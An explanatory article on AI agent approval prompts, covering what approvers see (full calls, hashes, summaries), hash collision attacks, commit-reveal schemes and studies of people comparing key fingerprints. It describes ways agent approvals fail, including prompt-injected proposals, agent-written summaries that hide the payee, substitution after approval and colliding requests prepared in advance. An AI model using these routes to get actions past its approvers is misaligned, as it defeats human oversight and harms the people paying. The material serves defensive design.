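# Approving a fingerprint or summary of an AI agent's action instead of its content

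## What an approval covers: content, fingerprint and summary

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, edit files, send messages or make payments. To use a tool, the agent issues a tool call, which contains the tool's name and the exact arguments to pass to it. In the Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools, a simple call consists of the tool name "search", the argument "otters" and some technical metadata. Similarly, an agent that handles a company's bills might call a tool named "pay" with four arguments: the payee Harlow Paper, the account number 60428817, the amount £4,200 and the reference "March invoice".

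Many products pause before such a call runs and ask for approval. The approver may be a person or an automated approver, a program (usually another language model) that accepts or refuses in the person's place. The content is the full action or document up for approval. Approvers often decide from something shorter: a one-line summary, a diff (a list of the lines that an edit adds and removes), the last digits of an account number, or a hash (a fixed-length value computed from the content). These short forms save time, since content can run to thousands of lines, but what the computer then does may differ from what the approver looked at.

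### What current products ask people to approve

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026, along with 59 academic papers and 26 security plugins. Fifteen of the 21 systems pause for approval while the agent is working. The survey relied on public documentation, and one researcher classified most of the material and a second spot-checked it, so its counts are better evidence of the general pattern than of any one product.

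What people approve varies a good deal. Most of the 15 systems ask about single commands or calls, and some tie the approval to the tool rather than the literal command. Devin, a software engineering agent, asks for approval of a plan and later of the finished code, and GitHub's Copilot command-line agent can accept one approval for a whole session. The displays vary as well. Wang and colleagues report that the agent Manus, by default, does little more than ask the user whether to allow the action. Other products print the raw command, which a programmer can judge but most other people cannot. Diffs and written plans are the most informative displays, and they accompany file edits and plan approvals, while a prompt about a command usually shows one line.

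Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, reproduces an approval prompt that shows a description, "Run the test suite", above the literal command, `npm test`. The user can refuse, accept once, accept and switch the session to a mode with fewer prompts, or accept and stop being asked about `npm test *`, where the asterisk stands for any further text. The last choice creates a permanent rule for the whole code repository. Claude Code offers the wider options only when the prompt can show everything they would allow. Plans work differently because one way of accepting them, Anthropic explains, also moves the session into "auto mode", which changes how Claude Code handles every later action in that session.

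Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, confines most work to a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it requests approval to edit files outside the workspace or to use the network, and it can also request approval for a call to a connected app when the tool comes with a label indicating side effects.

Wang and colleagues wrote that no deployed system trusted a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe. Some products have since moved toward doing so. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic now makes this the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions, though users can still write rules that force a prompt. Codex has an optional automated reviewer, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the reviewer's input as including a "compact transcript" of the session.

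No common standard defines what an approver should see. The July 2026 specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but leaves the form of the interaction to each application.

### What a hash guarantees

A hash function takes an input of any length and returns an output of fixed length, called the hash or digest and written here as *h*. The same input always gives the same *h*, and changing any part of the input, even one digit of an account number, gives a different *h*. For this reason, one definition collected in the glossary entry *hash function* from NIST, the US standards institute, likens a hash to a fingerprint of a file. People also use "fingerprint" for a hash that a program has shortened to make it easier to read.

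Two properties of the hash function matter for approvals. Preimage resistance means that nobody can feasibly work back from *h* to an unknown input (the "preimage", which here is the content). Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same *h*. NIST's *Hash Functions* rates SHA-256, a widely used function with a 256-bit output, at 256 bits of strength for preimage resistance and 128 bits for collision resistance, which means that breaking them would take roughly 2^256 and 2^128 attempts.

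The second figure is smaller because an attacker looking for a collision can match any input against any other. N inputs form about N²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2^−256, so a match becomes likely once N is near 2^128. That is still far more inputs than an attacker could compute. Cutting the output to fewer bits lowers both figures, so a shorter fingerprint is easier to attack.

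Preimage resistance doesn't protect inputs that can be guessed. Anyone who can list the possible inputs can hash each one and look for *h*. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, illustrated this with Social Security numbers. There are only a billion possible numbers, and a laptop can hash them all in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee. The FTC wrote in 2024 that phone numbers and email addresses have the same weakness. Tool calls have it too. For example, someone who knows everything about a payment except the amount needs only 100 million guesses to cover every sum up to a million pounds, to the penny. Commitment schemes deal with this by mixing a long random value into the input.

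Binding means that an approval is valid only for the exact content approved. A hash makes binding possible, but the system also has to store *h* with the approval, compute the hash of the call again just before running it, and refuse to run it if the two hashes differ. This works even if the approver has never seen the content.

People have for years approved fingerprints of content they could not independently check. *WYSIWYS Extensions to the Estonian ID Card Browser Signing Architecture* (Veromann, 2021) describes how Estonians confirmed bank payments online at that time. The bank's website sent a hash to an extension in the customer's browser, the customer typed a PIN, and the identity card signed the hash. Nothing on the customer's side displayed the document that had been hashed, so the customer had to trust that the bank's site had sent the hash of the payment shown on the page. This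 is blind signing, in which the signature is valid and legally binding but the signer cannot independently check what it covers.

### Summaries and full content

Unlike a fingerprint, a summary such as "Pay Harlow Paper's March invoice, £4,200" gives the approver something to agree or disagree with, but it does not tie the approval to one specific call. If account numbers have eight digits, this summary fits 100 million possible payments, one for each account number. And when the agent writes the summary, a mistaken or compromised agent controls both the description and the action.

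Showing the full content can both inform the approver and bind the approval to that content, provided the approver reads it and the screen shows it faithfully. A faithful screen is one that trusted code computes from the content that will run, not from the proposer's description of it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) adds that different calls must produce visibly different screens. A program that prints only the last four digits of an account number fails this requirement even though it works from the real call, because two accounts can share those digits.

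Even a complete display shows the approver only one possible rendering of the underlying data. In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues criticised the slogan "what you see is what you sign" because signers never see the bits they sign. They instead require that the document as displayed on the signer's machine be semantically equivalent to the document as displayed on the machine of anyone who later checks the signature. The two displays need not look identical, just as a blurry fax of an order is still a valid order if the recipient can read all of it. With agents, the machine that executes the call also interprets it, so its interpretation must agree with the approver's.

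### From proposal to effect

Between an agent's request and a change in the world there are six points at which to ask what happened.

1. The proposed action. The agent may propose the wrong thing, through its own error or because text it has read, such as an email or a web page, contained hostile instructions.
2. The display. It may omit, shorten or misdescribe the part that matters.
3. The approver's understanding. A person may not read the display, may lack the knowledge to judge it, or may have nothing to compare it with.
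4. The authorisation. The system may take a yes to cover more than the approver saw, as with a grant for a whole session. The record may be thin as well. *Guarded Commits* (2026), a design for approvals in automated workflows, addresses logs that keep the decision and lose the evidence the person reviewed.
5. The action that runs. It may differ from the authorised one. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten agent runtimes, the software that executes tool calls, and could measure binding in eight. In four of those, something could still change the call after approval.
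6. The effect. A command can do more than its text says. Anthropic has Claude Code ask before it changes to a new directory and runs the version-control program `git` there, because the directory may contain scripts that `git` will execute. Effects also add up across calls, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) is about actions that are acceptable singly and complete a forbidden sequence.

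Kodathala and colleagues identify three places where an approval can fail: what the human sees, what the human's device signs, and what the system executes. They deliberately exclude cases where a person knowingly approves a harmful action that was shown truthfully. That is reasonable for a security proof, but whether approval protects anybody also depends on whether the person understands the action and on what the action does. Even the literal command in Claude Code's sample prompt, `npm test`, is shorthand, because it runs whatever script the project's settings list under "test", and an agent with permission to edit files may have rewritten that script shortly before.

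The display can change the outcome. For example, suppose a fraudster altered Harlow Paper's invoice before the agent read it. The company has always paid Harlow Paper at account 71350942, but the agent now proposes to pay account 60428817.

In the first case, the approver sees only "Approve request *h*?" and learns only that some request is waiting. If the system checks the hash before it pays, the authorisation covers only this call and nobody can alter the account afterwards, but the money still goes to the fraudster. To know what they are approving, the approver would have to obtain the call some other way, read it, and compute its hash on a trusted machine.

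With the one-line summary, the approver can check that an invoice is due and that £4,200 is the right sum. Both are true, and the approver accepts without ever seeing the account number. If the system ties the approval to "the pending payment" instead of the exact arguments, software could also replace the account after approval, and the summary would still match. European payment rules guard against part of this. Kodathala and colleagues explain that the rules require the payer to see the amount and the payee, and require a change to either to invalidate the authentication code.

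Finally, the screen prints all four arguments, computed from the stored call, and the system will run only that call. The approver compares 60428817 with the company's ledger, finds the mismatch and refuses. This check depended on an accurate display, an approver who read all eight digits, and access to the ledger. Without the ledger, the approver could not have told that the account number was wrong, and would have been not much better off than with the summary. The full display also would not reveal every mistake. If the account had been correct but a colleague had already paid the invoice that morning, the approver could have read every field, found nothing wrong, and paid Harlow Paper twice.

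## Signing the hash of a document, and commit-reveal schemes

If a payment system runs only the call whose hash the approver accepted, it relies on no other call having the same hash. Digital signatures rely on the same assumption, and researchers have shown what happens when it fails for two widely used hash functions.

To sign a document, software computes the document's hash and applies the signer's private key to that hash. The recipient hashes the document again and uses the signer's public key to check that the signature matches the result. Software hashes the document first because the signing operation takes a short input of fixed length, and documents vary in length. Because the signature is computed from the hash, it is also valid for any other document with the same hash, and the recipient cannot tell which document the signer read. Pairs of documents with the same hash must exist,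 since there are more possible documents than hashes, so security depends on nobody being able to find such a pair.

### A letter and an order with one hash

In June 2005, Daum and Lucks produced such a pair for MD5, a 128-bit hash function then in wide use. *Hash Collisions (The Poisoned Message Attack)* (Daum and Lucks, 2005) presents the attack as a story. Alice, an intern, is leaving the office of Julius Caesar, who has written her a letter of recommendation on paper. She asks him to sign an electronic copy. He opens the file, sees the same letter and signs. But Alice has also prepared an order that gives her access to Caesar's secret documents, and the two files have the same MD5 hash. She attaches his signature to the order and takes it to the person in charge of those documents, who finds the signature valid.

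Daum and Lucks found MD5 collisions in a few hours on an ordinary PC, using a method that Xiaoyun Wang and Hongbo Yu had already published. The colliding data look like random bits, and the attacker has little control over them, so many practitioners had concluded that the collisions were harmless. Daum and Lucks got around this limit by using PostScript files, which are small programs that draw a page. Each of their files contained both texts, and the files differed only in a random-looking block that determined which text appeared on the screen. In the mailing-list post *Collisions for hash functions*, Lucks (2005) offered the files as a way to explain the danger to managers, customers and children.

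One reader objected that Caesar had really signed a program. De Weger (2005) agreed in a reply, also titled *Collisions for hash functions*, but pointed out that most people think of a document as static data. Opening either file in a plain text editor would have exposed the trick at once. Gebhardt, Illies and Schindler, in *A Note on the Practical Value*, showed that the problem was not limited to PostScript by building similar pairs of PDF, TIFF and Word 97 files.

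Caesar had read the content on his own screen before he signed. A sound hash function would have stopped Alice from substituting a second file, but it would not prevent every version of the trick. A single file could display the letter on Caesar's machine and the order on the archivist's. That file has only one hash, so Caesar's signature would cover it whatever hash function he used. Lioy and colleagues' requirement that the two displays be equivalent is aimed at this kind of case.

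### The forged certificate authority of 2008

Three years later, the signer was a certification authority (CA), a company with an automated service. CAs vouch for websites by signing certificates that tie a site's name to its public key. Browsers come with a list of trusted CAs and accept the certificates those CAs sign. In *MD5 considered harmful today*, Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues (2008) describe buying an ordinary website certificate from one of these CAs and moving its signature to a second certificate, which the CA had never seen. The second certificate made its holders a CA, so browsers would have trusted any certificate they issued for any site, including a bank's.

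The 2005 technique could not do this because it needed two files that were identical up to the colliding block, and two such certificates would have named the same holder. The team instead used a chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker picks two different beginnings and then computes blocks that make the two hashes match. They hid the block for the genuine certificate inside its public key, where random-looking data are normal, so even someone inspecting that certificate carefully would probably have found nothing suspicious.

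They also had to predict the certificate's content, because the CA fills in the serial number and validity period and the computation took up to three days. RapidSSL, the CA they chose, issued each certificate exactly six seconds after the customer's last click and numbered its certificates in sequence. The team guessed the serial number, bought certificates to advance the counter towards it, and succeeded on the fourth weekend. They used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles and spent US$657 on certificates. As a precaution, they dated the forgery to August 2004 so that browsers would reject it as expired.

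MD5 collisions had been public since 2004, yet about 9,000 of the 30,000 trusted certificates that Sotirov and colleagues collected in 2008 still had MD5 signatures. RapidSSL's owner stopped using MD5 for its certificates as soon as the result came out. For any certificate authority that could not switch at once, the team described what they called a band-aid, making serial numbers random. This works because a proposer who cannot predict part of the content cannot prepare a colliding pair in advance. The same idea applies to any approval in which the proposer writes the content and the approving side can add a random value before hashing it.

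At least one attacker has used this method. Flame, espionage malware discovered in the Middle East in 2012, infected Windows machines through a forged signature on a Windows update. Later analysis proved that the forgery relied on a chosen-prefix attack on MD5 that was secret at the time, according to *The first collision for full SHA-1* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017).

### SHA-1 in 2017 and 2020

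Many systems adopted SHA-1, which has a 160-bit output, as their standard after MD5. Cryptographers had known since 2005 that it was weaker than its length suggested, but nobody had produced a collision, and much of the industry put off replacing it. In 2017 Stevens and colleagues published two PDF files with different visible contents and the same SHA-1 hash. This took about 2^63.1 evaluations of SHA-1's core function, or roughly 6,500 years on one processor and 100 years on one graphics card. Renting the machines for the more expensive second phase would have cost between US$110,000 and US$560,000, depending on how long the attacker was willing to wait for low prices. For comparison, Stevens, Karpman and colleagues estimated that an MD5 collision takes 30 seconds on a smartphone and that a brute-force SHA-1 collision would take 12 million graphics cards a year.

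The PDF files still had to share a beginning. In *SHA-1 is a Shambles* (2020), Leurent and Peyrin removed that restriction with the first chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1. Renting 900 graphics cards for two months cost them US$75,000. They estimated that a repeat would cost US$45,000 and an ordinary collision US$11,000.

Their demonstration used PGP, a system for encrypting and signing messages in which people vouch for one another by signing each other's keys. Leurent and Peyrin made one key in the attacker's name, with a picture, and another in a victim's name. A third party who checks the attacker's identity and signs the first key has also unknowingly signed the second. The attacker can then sign documents as the victim. After Leurent and Peyrin reported this, the developers of GnuPG, a widely used PGP program, changed its modern version to reject SHA-1 signatures.

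In all of these demonstrations, the attacker prepared both documents before the signer signed either. None of the methods would let someone find a second document with the same hash as one that an honest person had already written and signed. Sotirov and colleagues therefore told owners of ordinary MD5 certificates that they did not need to replace them. But an AI agent writes the call that it submits for approval, so the agent, or whoever has gained control of it, is in Alice's position.

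### SHA-256 in 2026

The usual replacement is SHA-256, which no published attack has broken. It processes each block of input in 64 steps, and cryptanalysts measure progress by how many steps they can attack in a shortened version. For over a decade the best collision attack reached 31 steps, and for a long time that attack was only theoretical. *The first practical collision for 31-step SHA-256* reports an actual colliding pair, found in 1.2 hours on 64 processor threads.

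Progress sped up in 2026. *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) attacked 37 steps, the first increase in 12 years. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) extended practical collisions to 35 steps. In June, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) reduced the work for 36 steps to 2^58.1, less than the SHA-1 collision of 2017 required, and reached 38 steps with 2^104.3 work. (The 39 steps in the title apply to SHA-512, a related function with a longer output.) Going from 36 steps to 38 multiplies the work by about 2^46, and the full SHA-256 has 26 more steps.

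These teams searched with SAT and SMT solvers, programs that look for values satisfying a large set of logical conditions. Language models have also begun to contribute to cryptanalysis, though so far against other targets. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and an improved attack on seven of the ten rounds of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affects systems in use. The AES attack is more relevant here because AES, like SHA-256, gets its strength from repeated scrambling rather than from a hard problem in number theory. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer Aumasson (2026) thought the model's failure to find a stronger attack was perhaps more significant than the attack it found.

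A signature can also fail through its key. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that in November 2026 AI agents lowered the cost of forging signatures made with 1024-bit RSA keys, an outdated length, while keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. In *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, Birch (2026) looked for AI progress against the cryptography in everyday use and found some, "but not yet where it matters most". Birch also relayed reports that the large AI companies have begun testing their newest internal models against important protocols. With MD5 and SHA-1, years passed between the first weakness and the first forgery. The next hash function to break might do so with less warning, so a system that relies on stored hashes should record which function produced them and keep the content so that it can be rehashed.

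### How many trials a match takes

If a hash function has no weakness, an attacker can only try inputs and compare the results. Suppose the output has n bits, and someone hashes q different inputs. With about q²/2 pairs to compare, the chance that none matches is about e^(−q²/(2·2^n)). Setting this to one half and solving for q gives

q = √(2 ln 2) × 2^(n/2) ≈ 1.18 × 2^(n/2).

That many trials give an even chance of a collision. Stevens and colleagues use the average number of trials needed to find one, which is slightly higher, at √(π/2) × 2^(n/2), or about 1.25 × 2^(n/2). Finding different content with the same hash as a given piece of content takes far more trials, 2^n on average, because each trial has only a 2^−n chance of producing that particular hash.

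| Length of digest | Trials for an even chance that some two contents match | Average trials to match a given content |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits (8 hexadecimal characters) | about 77,000 | about 4.3 billion |
| 64 bits (16 characters) | about 5.1 billion | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| 128 bits (MD5's length) | 2.2 × 10^19 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| 160 bits (SHA-1's length) | 1.4 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^48 |
| 256 bits (SHA-256) | 4.0 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^77 |

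Stevens and colleagues measured about 10 million SHA-1 evaluations a second on one processor core and about 3.7 billion on a gaming graphics card. At those rates, the core can run 77,000 trials in under a hundredth of a second, and the card can run 4.3 billion in little more than a second. SHA-256 is somewhat slower to compute, but not by enough to make a 32-bit digest safe. With the full 256 bits, a billion such cards would need more than three trillion years for an even chance of finding a collision.

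The figure of 77,000 is for a match between any two contents. Alice needs a harmless version to match a harmful one, and about 55,000 versions of each give her an even chance. Versions are very easy to make, since she can change a document's spacing, phrasing or reference number without changing what it does.

Eight characters of a hash beside an approval button can help a person tell two pending requests apart, if the person compares them, but they don't protect against a proposer who wants two requests to look the same. A system that shows eight characters can still be safe if it compares all 64 itself. If it compares only the eight, it could add a random value after the proposer submits the request, but raising the work from tens of thousands of trials to 4.3 billion would delay the proposer by only a few seconds.

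### Committing to content and revealing it later

People also use hashes to commit to content before anyone else has seen it. For example, a council might sell a used van by sealed bids. Each bidder wants to keep their bid secret until the deadline, and everyone wants to be sure that nobody changes a bid after seeing the others. A commit-reveal scheme meets both needs without sealed envelopes.

1. Each bidder decides on a bid *m* and generates a long random value *r*, for example one of 256 bits.
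2. The bidder computes *c* = H(*m*, *r*), where H is the hash function, and publishes *c*. The bidder keeps *m* and *r* secret.
3. After the deadline, each bidder publishes *m* and *r*.
4. Anyone can now compute H(*m*, *r*) and check that the result equals the *c* that the bidder published earlier. The highest bid that passes the check wins.

The value *c* is called a commitment, and a good one has two properties. Hiding means that nobody can learn about *m* from *c*. More exactly, an observer who names two possible bids and receives a commitment to one of them cannot tell which it is with a chance noticeably better than a coin toss. Binding means that the bidder cannot open *c* in two ways, by finding two different bids *m* and *m′*, with random values *r* and *r′*, for which H(*m*, *r*) = H(*m′*, *r′*). Because of hiding, a corrupt official has nothing to pass on to a friend. Because of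 binding, a bidder who has seen the rival bids is stuck with the original one. (Unlike a binding approval, a binding commitment restricts the author of the content, whether or not anybody has approved it.)

Binding follows from collision resistance, since two ways of opening the same *c* would be a collision. Hiding requires a further assumption, because a function could resist collisions and still copy part of its input into its output. The usual assumption is that H behaves as if it returned a fresh random value for every new input.

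### Approving a commitment before the reveal

Suppose an agent submits *c* to an approver, who accepts it. The agent later reveals the action, and the system checks it against *c* and runs it. Like someone who answers yes to "Approve request *h*?", the approver has accepted an action without knowing what it is. Nobody can substitute a different action, but a payment to the fraudster who altered Harlow Paper's invoice would still go through. A better commitment scheme would not help, because the better it hides *m*, the less the approver can find out.

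The council can safely accept commitments it cannot read because it will accept any bid and chooses a winner only after the reveal. An approver can do the same if accepting *c* means only that the commitment has been received and can no longer be changed, and if the approver makes a second decision after seeing the action. Without that second decision, the approver would be authorizing an action it has not seen.

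With a zero-knowledge proof, the committer can show that the hidden content *m* obeys a stated rule, for instance that a payment is below £5,000, and disclose nothing else. The fraudulent payment would pass this check because it is for £4,200.

### What can still go wrong

A commitment may fail to fix or hide content even when the hash function is sound. The simplest mistake is to leave out the random value *r*. A rival can then guess the bid, as with Social Security numbers, because there are only 20,000 whole-pound bids up to £20,000. The bidder also needs a new *r* for each auction, because *r* is published when the bid is revealed, and rivals who know it can guess the next bid if it uses the same *r*.

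A commitment also doesn't show how many others its author has made. A tipster can commit to all 1,024 possible combinations of results for ten tennis matches, reveal only the one that came true, and appear to have predicted every match. In the auction, a bidder with several false names can submit several bids and open only the lowest that wins. Organisers prevent this by, for example, allowing one commitment for each registered participant, or listing all commitments publicly and requiring participants to open every one. Similarly, an agent that gets forty digests approved and then runs only one of the actions has made its choice after the approval.

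A commitment scheme cannot force anyone to reveal what they committed to. In an auction, the bidder who opens last has seen all the other bids and may prefer not to reveal their own, so auctions often require a deposit that bidders lose if they don't open their bids. With approvals, a missing reveal is more likely to result from bad records. An investigator who has the commitment *c* and the random value *r* but not the message *m* can test guesses about what the approver accepted, but one who has only *c* cannot.

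The notation H(*m*, *r*) also leaves out a step. A hash function takes a single string, so the software must first join *m* and *r*. If it just writes one after the other, a bid of 830 with the random value 0719 and a bid of 8300 with the random value 719 both give the string 8300719, and therefore the same hash. The bidder could then open the commitment as either £830 or £8,300 without finding a collision in H. Giving every field a fixed length, or writing each field's length in front of it, removes the ambiguity.

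Expert designers also make such mistakes. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, had AI agents search published cryptographic constructions for faults, and a researcher then judged the evidence. Eight constructions failed at their stated parameters or claims. Recurring causes included byte encodings without boundaries between fields. One signature scheme's hash gave two readable messages of equal length the same digest, and one commitment could be opened to every possible message, so it did not bind its author to any of them. Naskrecki located each failure one level above the construction's underlying mathematical assumption, so choosing SHA-256 is not enough to make a scheme secure.

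Finally, someone else can reuse a bare commitment in a way its author never intended. A bidder can copy a rival's *c*, wait until the rival reveals *m* and *r*, and then reveal the same values, matching the bid without having known it when committing. Hashing the bidder's name and the auction's number together with *m* and *r* prevents this. Approvals have a similar weakness. If the digest covers only the four arguments of the Harlow Paper payment, an identical call a week later has the same digest, so the old approval passes the hash check again and the company pays the March invoice twice. Approval systems for agents need to include something unique to each request in the hashed data and keep a record of which approvals they have already used.

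### Reading first and hashing afterwards

With the steps in the opposite order, the approver first reads the whole payment and decides whether it is right. The approver's own machine then hashes the content it displayed and signs or stores that hash, which the payment system checks before it pays. The approver still learns nothing from the hash, but has already judged the payment by reading it. The hash ensures that the payment that runs is the one the approver read.

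It also matters who computes the hash. However carefully the Estonian bank customers read the payment on the bank's page, nothing connected what they read to the hash they signed. That connection exists only if software the approver can trust produces both the display and the hash from the same copy of the content.

Some processes have good reason to use a commitment and also have the approver read the content. A company that invites tenders may want each supplier to commit to a price before seeing rivals' prices, so that the supplier can't change its own in response. After a supplier reveals its offer, the company checks it against the commitment *c* and reads it before accepting.

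Reading the content first does not help an approver who misses a wrong account number, and it did not help Caesar, whose hash function failed. It also does not settle anything the content only refers to. A hash covers only the data that went into it, so if an order says "at the current list price", the hash fixes those words, but the list can still change. Likewise, a hash of the command `npm test` does not cover the script it runs. To cover the script, the system has to include it in the hash, and the approver has to have read it too.

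## Comparing key fingerprints and checking printed ballots

A payment system can compare all 64 characters of a SHA-256 hash without missing a difference. Other systems rely on a person to compare two codes or check a printed ballot. Researchers have tested these human checks by planting errors and counting how many people notice them.

### Why programs ask people to compare fingerprints

When two people begin an encrypted conversation, their phones exchange public keys. An attacker who controls the connection can replace each key with one of their own, then read every message and pass it on without either phone showing anything unusual. To detect this, each phone computes a fingerprint from the keys it holds, and the two people compare fingerprints in person or over another channel, such as a phone call. WhatsApp and Signal show the fingerprint as 60 digits in twelve groups of five. Thirty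 digits come from each person's key, so a substituted key changes half of the code.

People who use SSH to log in to remote computers face the same problem. On the first connection to a server, SSH prints the fingerprint of the server's key, warns that it can't establish the server's authenticity, and asks whether to continue. Unless the user has a trusted copy of the fingerprint to compare against, typing "yes" is much like accepting "Approve request *h*?".

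### The price of a near match

A hurried person may accept a code with one wrong digit, which a computer would reject, so an attacker can settle for a code that is close. Turner, Shahandashti and Petrie (2023), in *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability*, calculated how much this reduces the attacker's work for WhatsApp's format. To match all 30 digits, an attacker needs about 10^30 trials. Each trial takes 5,200 rounds of hashing, because the programs repeat the hash to slow attackers down, so the total is 10^30 × 5,200, or about 2^112 rounds. If one group of five digits may be wrong, the total falls to 10^25 × 5,200, or about 2^95. That is 100,000 times less work, though still more than almost any attacker could do.

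A looser match saves the attacker far more work. In *An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations*, Dechand, Schürmann and colleagues (2016) considered an attacker who matches 80 bits of a 112-bit fingerprint: the first 24 and the last 24, since people tend to look at the ends, and any 32 of the 64 in the middle. A random string agrees with the target in about half of its middle bits, so nearly all the work goes into matching the ends. About 2^49 trials give a two-in-three chance of success. A deliberately slow hash function makes each trial expensive, and Dechand and colleagues used published estimates to put their attacker's costs between $610,000 and $16 billion.

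### Digits, words and sentences

Dechand and colleagues then tested whether people would notice such a match. They recruited 1,047 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants saw a business card beside a phone, each with a "security code", and clicked to say whether the two codes matched. Each person made 40 comparisons that counted, four of which were attacks.

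The study covered six ways of writing the same fingerprint. Hexadecimal, the usual format, and Base32 both mixed letters and digits. A third format used only digits. Two used lists of unrelated words from the encryption programs PGP and Peerio. The last used computer-generated sentences such as "Your line works for this kind power cruelly."

| Format | Attacks missed | Miss rate | Mean time per comparison |
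|---|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal | 50 of 479 | 10.4% | 11.2 seconds |
| PGP words | 39 of 444 | 8.8% | 13.0 seconds |
| Base32 | 38 of 447 | 8.5% | 10.2 seconds |
| Digits | 59 of 931 | 6.3% | 10.6 seconds |
| Peerio words | 28 of 487 | 5.7% | 8.7 seconds |
| Sentences | 28 of 936 | 3.0% | 12.3 seconds |

People missed attacks less than a third as often with sentences as with hexadecimal codes. With digits, they missed attacks about two fifths less often than with hexadecimal, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Sentences also caused more false alarms, about 1.5% against 0.5% for hexadecimal, mostly when a long sentence broke across lines on the phone. Dividing a hexadecimal code into larger or smaller groups did not significantly change how many attacks people caught.

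*Can Unicorns Help Users Compare Crypto Key Fingerprints?* (Tan, Bauer and colleagues, 2017) found a much wider range. The study tested eight formats in various configurations on 661 people, each of whom faced a simulated attack. The attacks succeeded 6% of the time with the best configuration and 72% with the worst. People found pictures quick and intuitive to compare, but some kinds of picture were much safer than others.

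Tan and colleagues also found that a method called compare-and-select performed poorly. The messaging program SafeSlinger uses a version of it, showing three sets of words and requiring the user to pick the set that appears on the other person's device. Having to choose may stop people from clicking "yes" automatically, but it doesn't ensure that they check for an exact match. If the attacker's code is a near match and the alternatives are random, the user can pick the near match simply because it looks closest.

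### Codes of 20, 40 and 60 digits

Turner and colleagues tested how the length of a code affects people's ability to compare fingerprints, using WhatsApp's layout. They gave each of 162 participants codes of one length and asked them to judge 20 pairs. Twelve pairs were identical, four were random, and four differed only in one group of five digits just after the midpoint. Participants accepted 13.2% of these near matches as matches at 20 digits, 30.9% at 40 and 43.5% at 60. At 60 digits, the full WhatsApp length, 39% of participants caught all four near matches and 31% caught none.

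People rarely made the opposite mistake, rejecting at most 2.7% of identical pairs at any length. They also rejected random pairs in a little over three seconds whether the codes were long or short, which suggests that they stopped at the first difference they saw. A user who has seen only obvious mismatches could therefore trust this kind of check too much.

Short codes aren't necessarily safer. One wrong group is a quarter of a 20-digit code but only a twelfth of a 60-digit one, so the longer codes being compared were also more alike. And short codes are much easier to forge. At 20 digits the attacker has to match only ten, so even a perfect match takes about 2^46 hashes, which someone with a few graphics cards could compute.

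Miss rates for numeric codes vary considerably between studies. According to Turner and colleagues, participants in Tan's experiment missed 35% of attacks on 48-digit codes, which is consistent with Turner and colleagues' own results, while Dechand's participants missed only 6.3% at 34 digits. Turner and colleagues suggest that Dechand's participants were unusually attentive. The attacks also differed, with Dechand and colleagues changing 32 of the 112 bits, more than a quarter of the code, and Turner and colleagues changing an eighth of their 40-digit codes. Miss rates therefore depend on the attack as well as the format, so neither figure can be assumed to hold for an approval screen.

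### Whether people compare at all

In these experiments, the researchers asked participants to compare codes. Dechand and colleagues told participants what the codes were for and did not test whether people would compare them unprompted. Another 931 people began the task but gave up, mostly after the first few comparisons, so the results come only from people patient enough to finish. Turner and colleagues excluded 22 people who had accepted a random pair as a match.

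Paid participants also see far more attacks than ordinary users do. In a pilot, Dechand and colleagues found that people who frequently saw attacks became better at spotting them. In daily life, nearly every comparison is between matching codes, so people have little reason to stay alert. But someone with a real secret to protect might take more care than someone earning two dollars for 20 comparisons.

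Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that most people do not check key fingerprints. Turner and colleagues cite Peter Gutmann's inquiry at two large organisations with several thousand computer-literate users, where staff could not recall or find a record of any user checking an SSH fingerprint against an outside copy. In *Performance and Usability of Visual and Verbal Verification of Word-based Key Fingerprints*, Livsey, Petrie and colleagues (2021) surveyed 62 participants. Fifty-eight used a secure messaging program and 54 agreed that private conversations were important, but 51 had never compared a fingerprint.

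Once the same people were asked to compare the codes, the typical participant caught every attack, whether they read both codes or listened to a recording of one. Each code had five words, and in the attacks two of them were wrong.

WhatsApp and Signal also let one phone scan a QR code from the other phone's screen. The software then compares every digit, which removes the problem of near matches. Scanning doesn't help the 51 people who had never tried to compare codes.

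### Lookalike wallet addresses

An address on Ethereum, a blockchain that people use to send cryptocurrency, is a fingerprint of the account's public key. Wallet software hashes the key and keeps the last 20 bytes, written as 40 hexadecimal characters. Hardly anyone can remember such a string, so people copy addresses from their list of recent transactions. Many wallets shorten each address in that list to its first and last few characters.

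A fraud called address poisoning exploits this. As *There Will Be Spam* (2026) explains, attackers generate an address with the same beginning and end as one the victim has dealt with, then make a transaction that puts it in the victim's history. If the victim later copies the wrong address, the money goes to the attacker. Each extra matching character multiplies the attacker's work by 16, so matching only a few at each end takes little computation.

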